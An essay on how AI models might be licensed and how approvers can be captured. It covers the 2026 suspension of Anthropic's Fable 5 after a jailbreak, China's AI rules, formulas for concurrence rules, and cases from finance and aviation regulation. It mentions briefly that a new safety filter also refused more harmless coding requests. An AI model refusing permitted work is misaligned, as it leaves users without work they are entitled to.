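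Accounts conflict about what happened the next day, Friday, June 12. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

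The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), almost three hours after the reported deadline. It took effect immediately. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before Anthropic could supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

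The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. The company's older models stayed available. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable. One customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

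The Commerce Department had not used its powers this way before. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it had long told companies that using cloud software remotely doesn't count as an export, and it had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

The government backed down in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

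By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

The effects spread to OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June, reportedly at the White House's request. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was deciding which organizations could use both companies' restricted models, although it called the arrangement voluntary.

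In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they had hit Anthropic within two hours of its refusal, as Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. Remarks like this make companies comply without an order.

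### Security or retaliation

The government had a serious reason to worry. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's letter said military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Mayer Brown doubts parts of the legal argument but says this fear had a factual basis. An honest approver weighing a possible attack on a power grid against a few weeks of lost service might well have blocked the model too.

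Officials may also have had information they couldn't publish. A source in Albergotti (2026), *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, said they acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this during the talks about the jailbreak.

The public technical evidence is weaker than the order suggests. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and much less capable models, could produce the same exploit code. The government restricted none of those models. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. By June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

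An administration official answered that the other models didn't reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic judged Fable by what the jailbreak had let people do, which was nothing new. The government seems to have judged it by what it could do if someone found a better jailbreak, and by that standard Fable did differ from its rivals. Either standard could be a reasonable basis for a rule, but nobody had announced which one applied.

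The argument that officials retaliated against Anthropic rests largely on what they said about the company. Some had "relished" giving it the supply-chain label, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that after the suspension, one official complained, "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix". A company's attitude may matter if it affects how fast the company repairs a flaw, but whether officials feel respected shouldn't matter.

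Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, and some facts support him. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic, it also held back OpenAI, and it lifted the controls after a technical fix. But a government that wanted to make a company cooperate might also lift controls once the company had made promises. The motives could easily have been mixed. A defense expert quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) said that the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta" even if the security concern was real.

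Commerce didn't publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out. The public still can't tell how good the evidence of Chinese access was, what Amodei said on the phone, or whether officials would have responded the same way to such a report about a favored company. No one can show that the block was wrongful either, because there was no standard to compare the model with.

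### What critics want instead

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes licensing of any kind and expects it to punish companies that the government disfavors. But it considers the 2026 arrangement, which it calls a "licensing system in disguise", worse in some ways than an FDA for AI, because a formal agency must at least give technical reasons and allow appeals. In October, a second Cato essay warned that a president could use the same powers against a company whose model he considered too "woke". The essay goes too far in claiming that a company can't turn to the courts, since one of Anthropic's customers had already sued. But a lawsuit is much harder to win when the government hasn't published its reasons.

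Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who have no sympathy for Anthropic's calls for regulation, still objected that a few officials had used their powers over unexplained concerns. Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, predict that companies will delay new models if they can't tell what might trigger the next order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, worried that laboratories would become less open with the government. This would seriously harm safety, because a company that expects punishment for a flaw has less reason to report it.

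Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had made a broader objection in April, before the suspension. He argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing regime would be "too deep a concentration of power", because AI is useful almost everywhere and both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the licensor. He prefers transparency rules, government testing for national security risks, and private organizations that check developers' safety claims. However, his plan gives nobody a clear power to stop a developer that ignores a bad result.

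Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government probably needs a say over truly dangerous models. The newsletter objects that the administration blocked the model after its release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, and under a law designed for something else. Anthropic, which had already called for a law allowing such blocks, made much the same complaint.

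These critics disagree about how much a good law can reduce the danger. Transformer and Anthropic hope clear rules would remove most of it, while Ball thinks the concentration of power is dangerous in itself.

### Plan B and the FDA

The FDA's handling of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill, gives Ball some support. Two administrations interfered even though the agency had a statute, scientific reviewers and decades of precedent.

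The FDA approved Plan B as a prescription drug in 1999. In 2003, the manufacturer applied to sell it without a prescription, and the agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor. In May 2004, a senior FDA official rejected the application, saying there was too little data on girls under 16. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that the officials who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it and didn't sign. Of the 67 such applications the FDA decided between 1994 and 2004, this was the only one it rejected after its advisers recommended approval.

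In 2006, the FDA allowed sales of the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription to women aged 18 and over. Federal judge Edward Korman ruled in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009) that political pressure had influenced the agency and that it had acted in bad faith. He ordered it to include 17-year-olds and to reconsider the remaining age limit. In 2011, the FDA's commissioner decided that a newer one-pill version was safe to sell without a prescription to buyers of any age, but Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled her. Korman ruled against the government again in April 2013, calling Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The FDA lifted the age limit for the one-pill version in June 2013.

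The interference began under a Republican president and resumed under a Democrat. Politicians were worried about how voters would react to teenagers buying the pill. The manufacturer suffered as a result but wasn't the target, whereas Anthropic's defenders say the Fable order was directed at Anthropic.

The FDA's formal process made the interference much easier to prove. It left a recorded vote, internal reviews and a long list of similar decisions, so investigators and a judge could compare the agency's handling of the pill with its normal practice. But the correction took ten years. The pill was still useful in 2013, whereas an AI model approved after even a two-year dispute would probably be obsolete.

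### Political content as an official test in China

China includes political requirements in its written rules for AI. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, AI services offered to the public must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities if they could influence public opinion. Their output must uphold "core socialist values" and may not encourage people to subvert state power or undermine national unity.

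A 2024 technical document sets numerical thresholds for this. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a list of questions it should not answer. It must refuse no more than 5 percent of a second list, which includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

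An official who stops a chatbot for criticizing the Communist Party is applying this standard faithfully. By the definition of political capture above, the regulator isn't captured, because it is using its powers for the purpose the law gave it. The faction got what it wanted when the government wrote the rules. Chinese developers do have a published threshold to aim for, which Anthropic lacked in June 2026. But under these rules, clear standards, expert testing and faithful officials only make political control more reliable.

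A law that lets an approver consider only specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, leaves less room for political capture than one that also includes bias or misinformation. But even a narrow law can't stop an official from exaggerating a listed danger, as Anthropic's defenders believe happened with Fable.

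## How adding approvers changes the risk of error and capture

Even under a narrow law, someone must judge how serious a listed danger is, and requiring a second approver to agree is an obvious check on that person. An industry that wants a bad model approved must then win over both approvers, but a political faction that wants a good model blocked can now succeed by winning over either one. The effect of a second approver therefore depends on how many approvers must agree and on whether the same influence would capture both.

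### How many must agree

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, defends having two offices do the same job, which people usually regard as waste. It describes an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that nobody could detect an error in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". A sole approver creates the same risk, because if it clears a bad model, no other office has reviewed that model.

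The benefit of a spare part is easy to calculate. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints an example by Jonathan Bendor, who extended Landau's argument. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100. A third such circuit lowers the chance of total failure to 1 in 1,000.

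Approvers who must all agree are like brakes, since any of them can stop the model. Let *p* now be the probability that someone who wants a particular decision has captured a given approver, and suppose that there are *n* approvers, captured or not independently of one another. An industry that wants a bad model released needs all of them, which has a probability of

*p*ⁿ.

A faction that wants to block a good model needs only one. The chance that every approver is free of its control is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the faction succeeds with a probability of

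1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If any one approver can clear a model alone, the two formulas swap. The industry then needs only one sympathetic approver, while the faction must control all of them.

The rule that states how many approvers must agree is called a concurrence rule. In general, if *k* of *n* approvers must agree, the industry needs to capture *k* of them to force an approval, and the faction needs *n* − *k* + 1 to force a block. With *p* = 0.2, the common rules give these results:

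| Concurrence rule | Chance of a captured approval | Chance of a captured block |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two approvers, both must agree | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Two approvers, either is enough | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Three approvers, all must agree | 0.008 | 0.488 |
| Three approvers, two must agree | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Five approvers, three must agree | 0.058 | 0.058 |

With two approvers, the risks of a wrongful approval and a wrongful block always add up to 2*p*, here 0.4, the same total as with one approver. Adding a second approver lowers one risk only by raising the other equally. Adding a third approver and deciding by majority reduces both. The chance that at least two of the three are captured is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or 0.104, about half the risk with a sole approver.

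The best voting rule depends partly on how harmful each of the two errors is. At these numbers, requiring two approvers to agree does less expected harm than a two-out-of-three vote if a captured approval is more than four times as harmful as a captured block. People will probably want unanimity if they mainly fear an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but a majority vote if they mainly fear political favoritism. A majority rule also does worse than a sole approver if *p* is above one half, so it won't help a government in which capture is normal.

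Withdrawing a model that is already on the market needs its own rule. If both approvers must agree to a recall, a developer can keep a dangerous model available by capturing either of them. If either can order a recall alone, a faction that captures one of them can remove a competitor's product.

### Capture is deliberate

People who want to capture an agency can study its approvers and target the weaker one, so the approvers' separate risks matter more than the average. Suppose one approver has a 5 percent chance of capture and the other 35 percent. The average is 20 percent, but compared with two approvers at 20 percent each, the chance that both are captured falls to under 2 percent, while the chance that at least one is captured rises to 38 percent. Under a unanimity rule, one approver who is very hard to capture protects well against bad approvals, however easy the other is to capture,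 but preventing bad blocks requires both to be hard to capture.

Adding approvers may also change *p*. In the earlier example of a hidden test result, a developer with $200 million at stake could offer an official something worth up to $10 million. If it has to win over two officials and divides its money equally, it can offer each one something worth at most $5 million. A unanimity rule doesn't create this difficulty for a faction that wants to block approval, since the faction can put all of its pressure on one person.

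The 0.04 in the table is the chance that both approvers are captured at a given time. Captured approvers usually stay captured for a while, so bad approvals are more likely to come in a run after a long period without trouble than to be scattered evenly at four per hundred models. A handful of developers could exploit such a run for several releases in a row.

### Honest mistakes

A second approver can also catch errors unrelated to capture. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out when this is worthwhile by comparing two ways to organize fallible people who decide on projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if it passes every level. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project on their own. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

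For example, suppose a competent and honest approver clears 90 percent of good models and 10 percent of bad ones, and that 10 of 100 models are bad. A sole approver would on average clear one bad model and block nine good ones. Two independent approvers who must agree would clear 0.1 bad models but block about 17 good ones. If approval from either were enough, they would clear 1.9 bad models and block about one good model.

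Requiring both approvers to agree is better here if a wrongful approval does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful block. If half of the models were bad, it would be better whenever a wrongful approval did more harm than a wrongful block. The case for a hierarchy gets stronger as the share of bad models rises.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their earlier comparison to committees. They analyzed the best committee size and level of consensus, taking into account the cost of evaluation. That cost matters a great deal in frontier AI because every additional approver needs specialists from the same small pool. Three thinly staffed approvers may each make so many mistakes that a majority vote among them is less accurate than the decision of one good team.

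Part of this theory fits AI approval well. Approvers make both kinds of error, and a developer that can choose among several licensors will keep applying until one approves, as the polyarchy model predicts. The theory's statistics are harder to apply. A company that screens thousands of investment projects can learn what share of them are bad, but an AI authority might see a few dozen models a year from five or six developers, and each model differs from the last. Without knowing whether 10 percent or 1 percent of models are bad, nobody can calculate the best concurrence rule with much confidence.

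The example also assumes that the two approvers make different mistakes. A single approver could block more bad models by being stricter. A second approver improves on that only if it brings new information, such as its own tests or a specialist who notices what the first team missed. If it reads the same file and reasons the same way, it will usually approve the same bad models.

### When approvers share a weakness

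On June 24, 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean. The aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged the engines, which restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash cloud. Downer (2009) recounts the case in *When Failure is an Option* to show what can go wrong when engineers multiply small probabilities. If two parts each have a 0.0001 chance of failing, multiplication gives a 0.00000001 chance that both fail, but this is correct only if the failures are independent.

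A failure of several safeguards at once because of a shared weakness is called a common-cause failure. Its effect on the capture formulas is large. Suppose each approver still has a 20 percent chance of capture, but half of that risk comes from something that would capture both together, such as an order from the president. The shared event has a probability of 0.1. If it doesn't happen, each approver has a separate risk of about 0.11, which keeps the total for each at 0.2. The chance that both are captured is now

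0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11,

nearly three times the original 0.04. More approvers hardly help. With three who must all agree, the chance of a captured approval is 0.101, and with any number it can't fall below 0.1. For a vote of two out of three, the risk of each error rises from 0.104 to about 0.13. The chance that a faction can block a model under the two-approver rule falls from 0.36 to 0.29, but only because the second approver has become more like a copy of the first.

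For an American AI authority, the most obvious shared source is the president. Requiring the Treasury Secretary to also sign the June 2026 order against Fable 5 would have added little independence, because he and the Commerce Secretary answer to the same president. Having one appointer also affects the quality of the approvers, even when nobody interferes. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralized. Depending on how well the president chooses, both approvers might be good or both might be poor.

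Adding honest approvers may not prevent an error if they all rely on the same evidence. If a developer withholds a damaging result and every approver relies on the developer's own report, ten approvers will clear the model as readily as one. Job protections and limits on contact with the industry won't help, because nobody has captured the approvers.

The third source is the small labor market, because approvers in different agencies would hope for jobs at the same few laboratories. That hope mostly pushes them toward approval, whereas a president can push them either way.

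Engineers have tried to reduce common-cause failures by making redundant parts different from one another. Downer reports that experiments show this is safer than using identical parts but less safe than true independence would be. Separate teams with similar professional backgrounds tend to arrive at similar designs when given the same description of a problem. For the same reason, two offices full of former laboratory staff would probably write similar tests.

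Redundant parts work better when they have different inputs. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so conditions that disrupt one instrument may not affect the others. Similarly, one AI approver could test the model itself while another examined the developer's internal records and reports from users. Parts can also fail together because the same people service them. Investigators found that the same staff had serviced all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 that suffered a multiple engine failure, and had left the same seals out of each. For some long flights over oceans, airlines must now have different people do the same job on different engines. Two AI approvers would create the same kind of risk if they hired the same contractor to run their tests.

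### Giving each regulator part of the information

The approvers discussed so far all examine the whole model. They could instead divide the work, with one office testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks and another testing whether it helps with biological weapons. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that dividing tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture, because it reduces each regulator's freedom to make harmful deals.

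The reason is that a regulator who knows only part of the truth doesn't know how much his silence is worth. An example much cruder than their model shows this. Suppose a cyber tester finds a serious problem. If the biological tests are clean, hiding the problem is worth $200 million to the developer, because it can then release its AI model. If the AI model has also failed the biological tests, the developer can't release it anyway, and hiding the cyber result saves only $20 million in later repairs.

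An official who sees both results can ask for the full $200 million when the biological tests are clean. If each dollar the developer spends is worth five cents to him, as before, he gains $10 million. An official who sees only the cyber result can't tell whether the biological tests are clean. If he wants to be sure that the developer will accept, he can ask for no more than $20 million, which is worth $1 million to him. A much smaller reward, or a modest risk of punishment, would be enough to keep him honest.

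Laffont and Martimort's result depends on the official being cautious and making only what they call "safe side-contracting offers", which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics.

An official willing to gamble could ask for $200 million and hope the biological tests were clean. In this example, the protection also disappears if the developer, which knows both results, proposes the price.

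In frontier AI, it is hard to keep the two regulators ignorant of each other's findings. They would deal repeatedly with the same few developers, and their staff would probably know one another. The regulators may also need to compare results, since a model's skills in one field can make it more dangerous in another.

Dividing the work also gives up the redundancy that Landau wanted. If only one office tests for cyber risks, a developer with a cyber problem needs to capture only that office, and the chance of a captured approval is *p* rather than *p*². Even if the division cut each office's risk from 0.2 to 0.1, that would still be higher than the 0.04 from two independent offices that both test everything. An authority could get some of each benefit by dividing most tests and duplicating the few that matter most.

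### When each approver relies on the other

Unlike mechanical parts, officials might put in less effort when they have backup. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a politician who decides how many agencies should handle a task, when the agencies have their own preferences and choose how hard to work. In this model, several agencies can be less effective than one because each may leave the work to the others.

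Suppose a thorough test finds a dangerous flaw 80 percent of the time and a quick test finds it 40 percent of the time. The thorough test takes three extra units of effort, and an agency values finding the flaw at ten units. A sole approver gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 units from being thorough, which exceeds the extra effort, so it runs the thorough test. Now suppose there are two agencies, and each values finding the flaw equally whichever of them finds it. If the other agency runs a quick test, being thorough raises the chance that at least one finds the flaw by only 24 percentage points, a gain of 2.4 units. If the other agency is thorough, the gain is 0.8 units. Both agencies therefore choose the quick test, and together they find the flaw 64 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one agency alone.

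The damage depends on how much effort an agency can save by relaxing. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short paper with a similar model, notes that the loss is small if relaxing a little saves enough effort, because nobody then needs to relax very much. Overworked testers with several models waiting would have a lot of effort to save. But agencies that publish separate findings would each risk embarrassment if the other found something they had missed, which would give them a reason to be thorough.

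Ting also found that redundancy helps a politician whose agencies don't share her aims, but helps less if even one of them has aims close to hers. Redundancy may be unnecessary if she can take away an agency's jurisdiction. These results are reassuring only when the politician's aims match the law's purpose. A president trying to capture AI approval could also threaten to take away a resistant agency's jurisdiction, or use a second agency to get around it. The threat is less useful to an honest legislature in a field where few other offices could take over the work.

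In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Besides common-cause failures and shirking, he described overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they trust the backup. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a cold launch in January 1986. The cold had made two rubber seals, called O-rings, less resilient. In the passages that Farnam Street reprints, managers at the booster rockets' manufacturer first wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the second O-ring backed up the first.

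An AI developer might likewise submit a model it had doubts about, assuming that one of two approvers would catch any serious problem. The first approver might clear it, assuming that the second would catch any such problem. Requiring each approver to record its decision before seeing the other's would reduce the approvers' temptation to rely on each other, but not the developer's temptation to rely on them.

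A backup can also hide faults. Downer describes a part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that did little unless another part failed. American regulators worried that it could break unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster. A second approver that always signs after the first could likewise fail as a check for years without anyone noticing. Duplication can expose errors, as Landau expected, but only if the approvers work separately and somebody investigates when they disagree.

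Some dangers grow with every approver, even if each one works carefully. If each office that holds an unreleased model's weights has a 1 percent chance a year of leaking them, five offices have almost a 5 percent chance a year of at least one leak. Boeing similarly concluded that two engines were safer than more on its 777, because each extra engine could also explode.

Sagan's warning is easier to accept than the numbers he used to illustrate it. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, noted that no public data showed how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added, and the larger force was no longer useless.

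Sagan's and Bunn's assumptions give closer results for two or three guards than for a large guard force. One guard is 75 percent effective. Two are 84 percent effective under Sagan's assumption and 87 or 92 percent effective under Bunn's. A third guard lowers effectiveness very slightly under Sagan's assumption and raises it to 90 or 97 percent under Bunn's. If approvers behaved like these guards, a second would be worth having in every case, and only the third would be in doubt.

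*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can't measure how much real officials shirk, but Bunn suggested comparing how guard forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. An AI authority could similarly give its approvers an occasional model with a known dangerous flaw, without telling them which model it was, and count how often each approver found the flaw alone and how often both missed it.

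## Concurrent jurisdiction and multi-agency approval in practice

No AI authority has run such a test. But governments have often given two or more bodies legal power over the same product or conduct, which lawyers call concurrent jurisdiction. American agencies share power in four main ways: they make one decision together, hold separate powers over the same deal, send their work to a central office for review, or each do a different part of the job.

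Dividing approval power among several authorities has generally protected better against capture by industry than against control by a president. Agencies in the same government often disagree about a company, but a president who cares about the decision can usually get the one he wants. States and foreign governments are harder for him to control, although Congress may soon take away some of the states' power.

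### One decision for nine agencies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and eight other departments and White House offices vote. A single member that sees an unresolved threat can force a full investigation. If the members still can't agree, the case goes to the president, who alone can block a deal.

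In December 2023, Nippon Steel of Japan agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $15 billion, including debt. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale, and both parties wanted votes in Pennsylvania, where U.S. Steel has its headquarters. In March 2024, long before the interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States had finished its review, President Biden said the company should stay in American hands. The committee reported in December 2024 that it couldn't agree, and Biden blocked the sale the next month. President Trump, who had also opposed the sale as a candidate, ordered a new review in April 2025. He approved the sale in June, after Nippon had promised more investment and given the government a veto over some of the company's decisions.

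A company would find it hard to capture this committee, because any one of its nine members could hold up the company's deal. But they did little to limit the president. Two presidents reached opposite decisions within six months, and the first had announced his view before the experts gave theirs.

### Separate powers over the same merger

When telephone companies merge, the Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) each review the deal under a different law. To block the merger, the department has to go to court and prove that it may substantially reduce competition. The FCC decides whether the companies may transfer their radio licenses, and the companies have to prove to the FCC that the transfer serves the public interest.

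When AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile USA for $39 billion in 2011, it faced review by both the Justice Department and the FCC, so winning over one agency wouldn't have saved the deal. The Justice Department sued in August. In November the FCC's chairman moved to send the deal to a lengthy hearing, and the companies withdrew their application before the commission could vote. The FCC published its staff's critical report anyway, and AT&T gave up in December.

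The same structure gives a political faction two agencies to pressure, and the faction will choose the one with the vaguer standard. In July 2025, the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, the owner of CBS, to Skydance, three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over a CBS interview. Skydance also promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC's chairman denied that the settlement had influenced the review. Even so, a "public interest" test leaves room for bargaining over news coverage, which a competition test does not. An AI approver with a narrow standard would offer little protection if a second approver could block the same model for almost any reason.

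### A second look from the White House

Since 1981, federal agencies have had to send their most important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks the rules' costs and benefits. OIRA's staff deal with many industries and depend on none of them, so they might notice when an agency has grown too close to the companies it regulates.

In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to lower the ozone limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion. Its scientific advisers had recommended a limit between 60 and 70. Business groups objected to the cost, and in September President Obama asked the agency to withdraw the rule, citing the weak economy. OIRA sent the draft back the same day. Four years later, the EPA adopted the limit of 70. Obama may have been right about the economy, but the second review gave industry another chance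 to block a rule it had failed to stop at the agency.

OIRA also mostly reviews actions that agencies propose, so it usually has nothing to review when an agency proposes no action. A similar office for AI that reviewed only decisions to block a model would catch some wrongful blocks but miss all wrongful approvals. To catch both, it would also have to review approvals, including routine ones.

### Splitting an agency in two

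The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems in reactors it was licensing. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research to another agency. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived at the new regulator.

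The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their rigs. In May 2010, a month after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three offices, for leasing, safety and revenue. Safety inspectors no longer worked for the people who sold the leases, but all three offices still answered to the Secretary.

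An AI authority could start with the same conflict. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that would write CAISI into statute, would require the center both to speed up the "secure innovation and adoption" of AI and to measure and reduce its national security risks. The conflict is tolerable in an office that writes voluntary guidelines, but Congress would be wise to move the promotional work elsewhere before giving CAISI any veto.

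### Two examiners for the same bank

None of these cases shows what a second regulator adds on average. The best evidence comes from banking. A bank with a state charter has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of the smaller healthy banks, every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and the same rating scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in deep trouble.

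Ordinarily, a regulator's harsh ratings might only mean that it has bad banks, or that weak banks have moved to a milder regulator. Here the calendar decides who examines a bank, so the bank's condition doesn't. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this schedule to compare state and federal ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. (Three of the four also wrote the study of the revolving door in banking described earlier.)

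If both supervisors were equally strict, each would be responsible for about half of the changes in ratings. The federal shares were as follows:

| Federal supervisor | Share of downgrades | Share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| Both together | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners made 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have to rely most on their own judgment. State examiners undid some federal downgrades at the next examination, so the average rating alternately worsened and improved.

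Banks responded to the tougher federal examiners by holding more capital, acknowledging more bad loans and reporting lower profits after an examination, though these changes were small. Some of the changes began in the two quarters before the examiners arrived, which suggests that banks prepared for the examination. Lending growth did not change.

The stricter federal examiners weren't necessarily right. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that the states were too lenient and found several. Banks failed more often in states where the gap was large, and a bank whose gap had been one standard deviation larger was 40 percent more likely to end up in serious trouble. These are correlations, and the best rate of bank failure isn't zero. The published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), claims only that the inconsistency "may adversely impact" regulation,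 whereas the 2013 draft said that it did.

The supervisors had often examined banks together before they began alternating years. After the change, ratings of state-chartered banks improved relative to similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. The supervisors were evidently stricter when they examined banks together. An AI authority that had two offices take turns to save work would lose part of the protection that joint review provides.

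The states' leniency had more to do with local jobs than with bribery or job offers. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half. Poorly trained and inexperienced state examiners were also more lenient. Measures of state corruption did not explain the leniency, and examiners in the lenient states moved into finance less often. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues had written in a 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* that capture by industry could explain some of the differences, but they found no support for that in the 2013 version.

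So a lone local supervisor would probably have rated banks too generously, most of all in a recession, when banks were weakest. This would have happened without any capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, and nobody would have had a second rating to compare with the supervisor's. A lone federal supervisor could also be biased, but the study can't measure that because it uses the federal ratings as its benchmark.

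### Choosing the mildest regulator

Having two regulators doesn't help if a company can choose between them. Banks can do this by changing their charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings institutions, was funded by fees from them and had a reputation for being accommodating. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to OTS supervision. According to Agarwal and colleagues, its previous supervisors had increased their scrutiny of its property appraisals and criticized one of its riskier types of loan.

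Washington Mutual was the largest institution under the OTS, with about $300 billion in assets, and paid more than a tenth of the agency's fees. The FDIC insured its deposits and had begun to worry about it, but the OTS resisted both a lower rating and the FDIC's requests for access. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase hadn't taken the bank over. Congressional investigators put much of the blame on the delay caused by the two agencies' conflict, and Congress abolished the OTS in 2010.

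Companies can shop for a regulator when approval from any one authority is valid everywhere, but not when each authority controls its own market or when all of them must agree. Competing national licensors for frontier models would have the same weakness as competing bank charters, especially if the licensors depended on developers' fees.

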